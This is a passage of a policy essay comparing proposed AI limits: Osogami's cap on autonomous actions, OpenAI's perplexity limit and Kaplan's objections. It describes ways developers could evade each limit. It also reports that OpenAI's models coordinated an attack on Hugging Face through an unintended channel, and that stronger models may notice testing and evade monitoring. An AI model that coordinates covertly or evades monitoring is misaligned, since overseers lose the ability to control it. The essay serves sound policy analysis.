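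The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2023. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a planning tool whose users approve nearly everything it proposes.

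A developer could also avoid the limit by making each action larger. If "run this program" is one permitted action, then running the paperclip program would count as one action, however many others it triggered. Osogami would let developers define both the actions and how to count them. He thinks this would encourage them to work out everything their agent is allowed to do, but it also gives them a reason to count as few actions as possible. He replies that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check individually. That would rule out any coding agent that can run whatever program it writes.

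Dividing the work is another way around the limit. If 700 copies can each take 100 actions, they can take 70,000 in total. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but he has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance. OpenAI's models coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a service that nobody had intended as a message board, so a regulator would have had no reason beforehand to count their actions together.

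### A limit on prediction

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't depend on whether a system acts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

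For example, a model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, so he expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better prediction. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

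He expects further major abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithm is natural), but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects such models to be harder to audit and better at noticing when someone is testing them. Both traits would make oversight harder even for a system that could take very few actions.

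Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than in the previous few years.

Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

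Comparing companies also requires care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models give a passage the same total log-probability of −120, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

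### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report on the exchange, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes these drawbacks.

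Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

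Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by making a model's perplexity worse without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z, because it gives that token a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

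Kaplan also objects that companies would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's history suggests that a perplexity limit would leave a lot of room for progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the pretraining of OpenAI's models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

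In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall. If this applies to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could slow progress by roughly half at most. The slowdown might be smaller, since companies under a limit would have more reason to improve everything else.

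Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because even an incomplete one would slow development and people could extend it later. They would also prefer to restrict research into better training methods, since companies could otherwise save up improvements and use them all as soon as the limit ended. They treat progress outside pretraining as a gap in the proposal. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, the problem is more serious, because the limit could lead companies to build different systems, some of them more dangerous.

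### What each limit covers

A limit on prediction would treat GPT-4o and o3 alike, but a list based on agency separates them. Casper and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o as the benchmark for systems too weakly agentic to list, but they listed o3 even before its release. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining had left the two models with roughly equal losses, and loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

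| System | Osogami's limit on autonomous actions | A limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy that drives warehouse robots | Covered: each movement can count as an action | Usually not covered, because it doesn't predict text |
| Planning tool built on a language model | Barely covered: a plan counts as one action | Covered if the underlying model predicts too well |
| Predictor | Barely covered: an answer counts as one action | Covered if it predicts text too well |
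| Many copies of a permitted language model | Covered if someone counts their actions together | Not covered |

A perplexity limit applies to a model before anyone decides how to use it. A developer can't avoid it by adding a "continue" button, and it doesn't depend on where an analyst draws the system's boundary. It also covers a company that sells a powerful model as a planning tool, knowing that customers can turn it into an agent with a short script. A limit on autonomous actions would apply only after customers had built the agent.

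But a perplexity limit could hold back the systems that some researchers consider safest. Scientist AI is supposed to become more useful by predicting better, without any training that rewards it for its effects on the world. A strict limit might stop its developers while leaving other companies free to train weaker predictors into capable agents. A limit on autonomous actions would allow honest predictors, including any that give excellent answers to someone building a weapon.

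Osogami and Kaplan both want to use more than one measure. Osogami would keep limits on training computation alongside his own. Kaplan would track perplexity, a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing for the ability to evade monitoring seems especially useful, because Carlsmith's case for the safety of non-agents relies on people noticing problems in time. Evaluators can run that test without first deciding whether the model is an agent.
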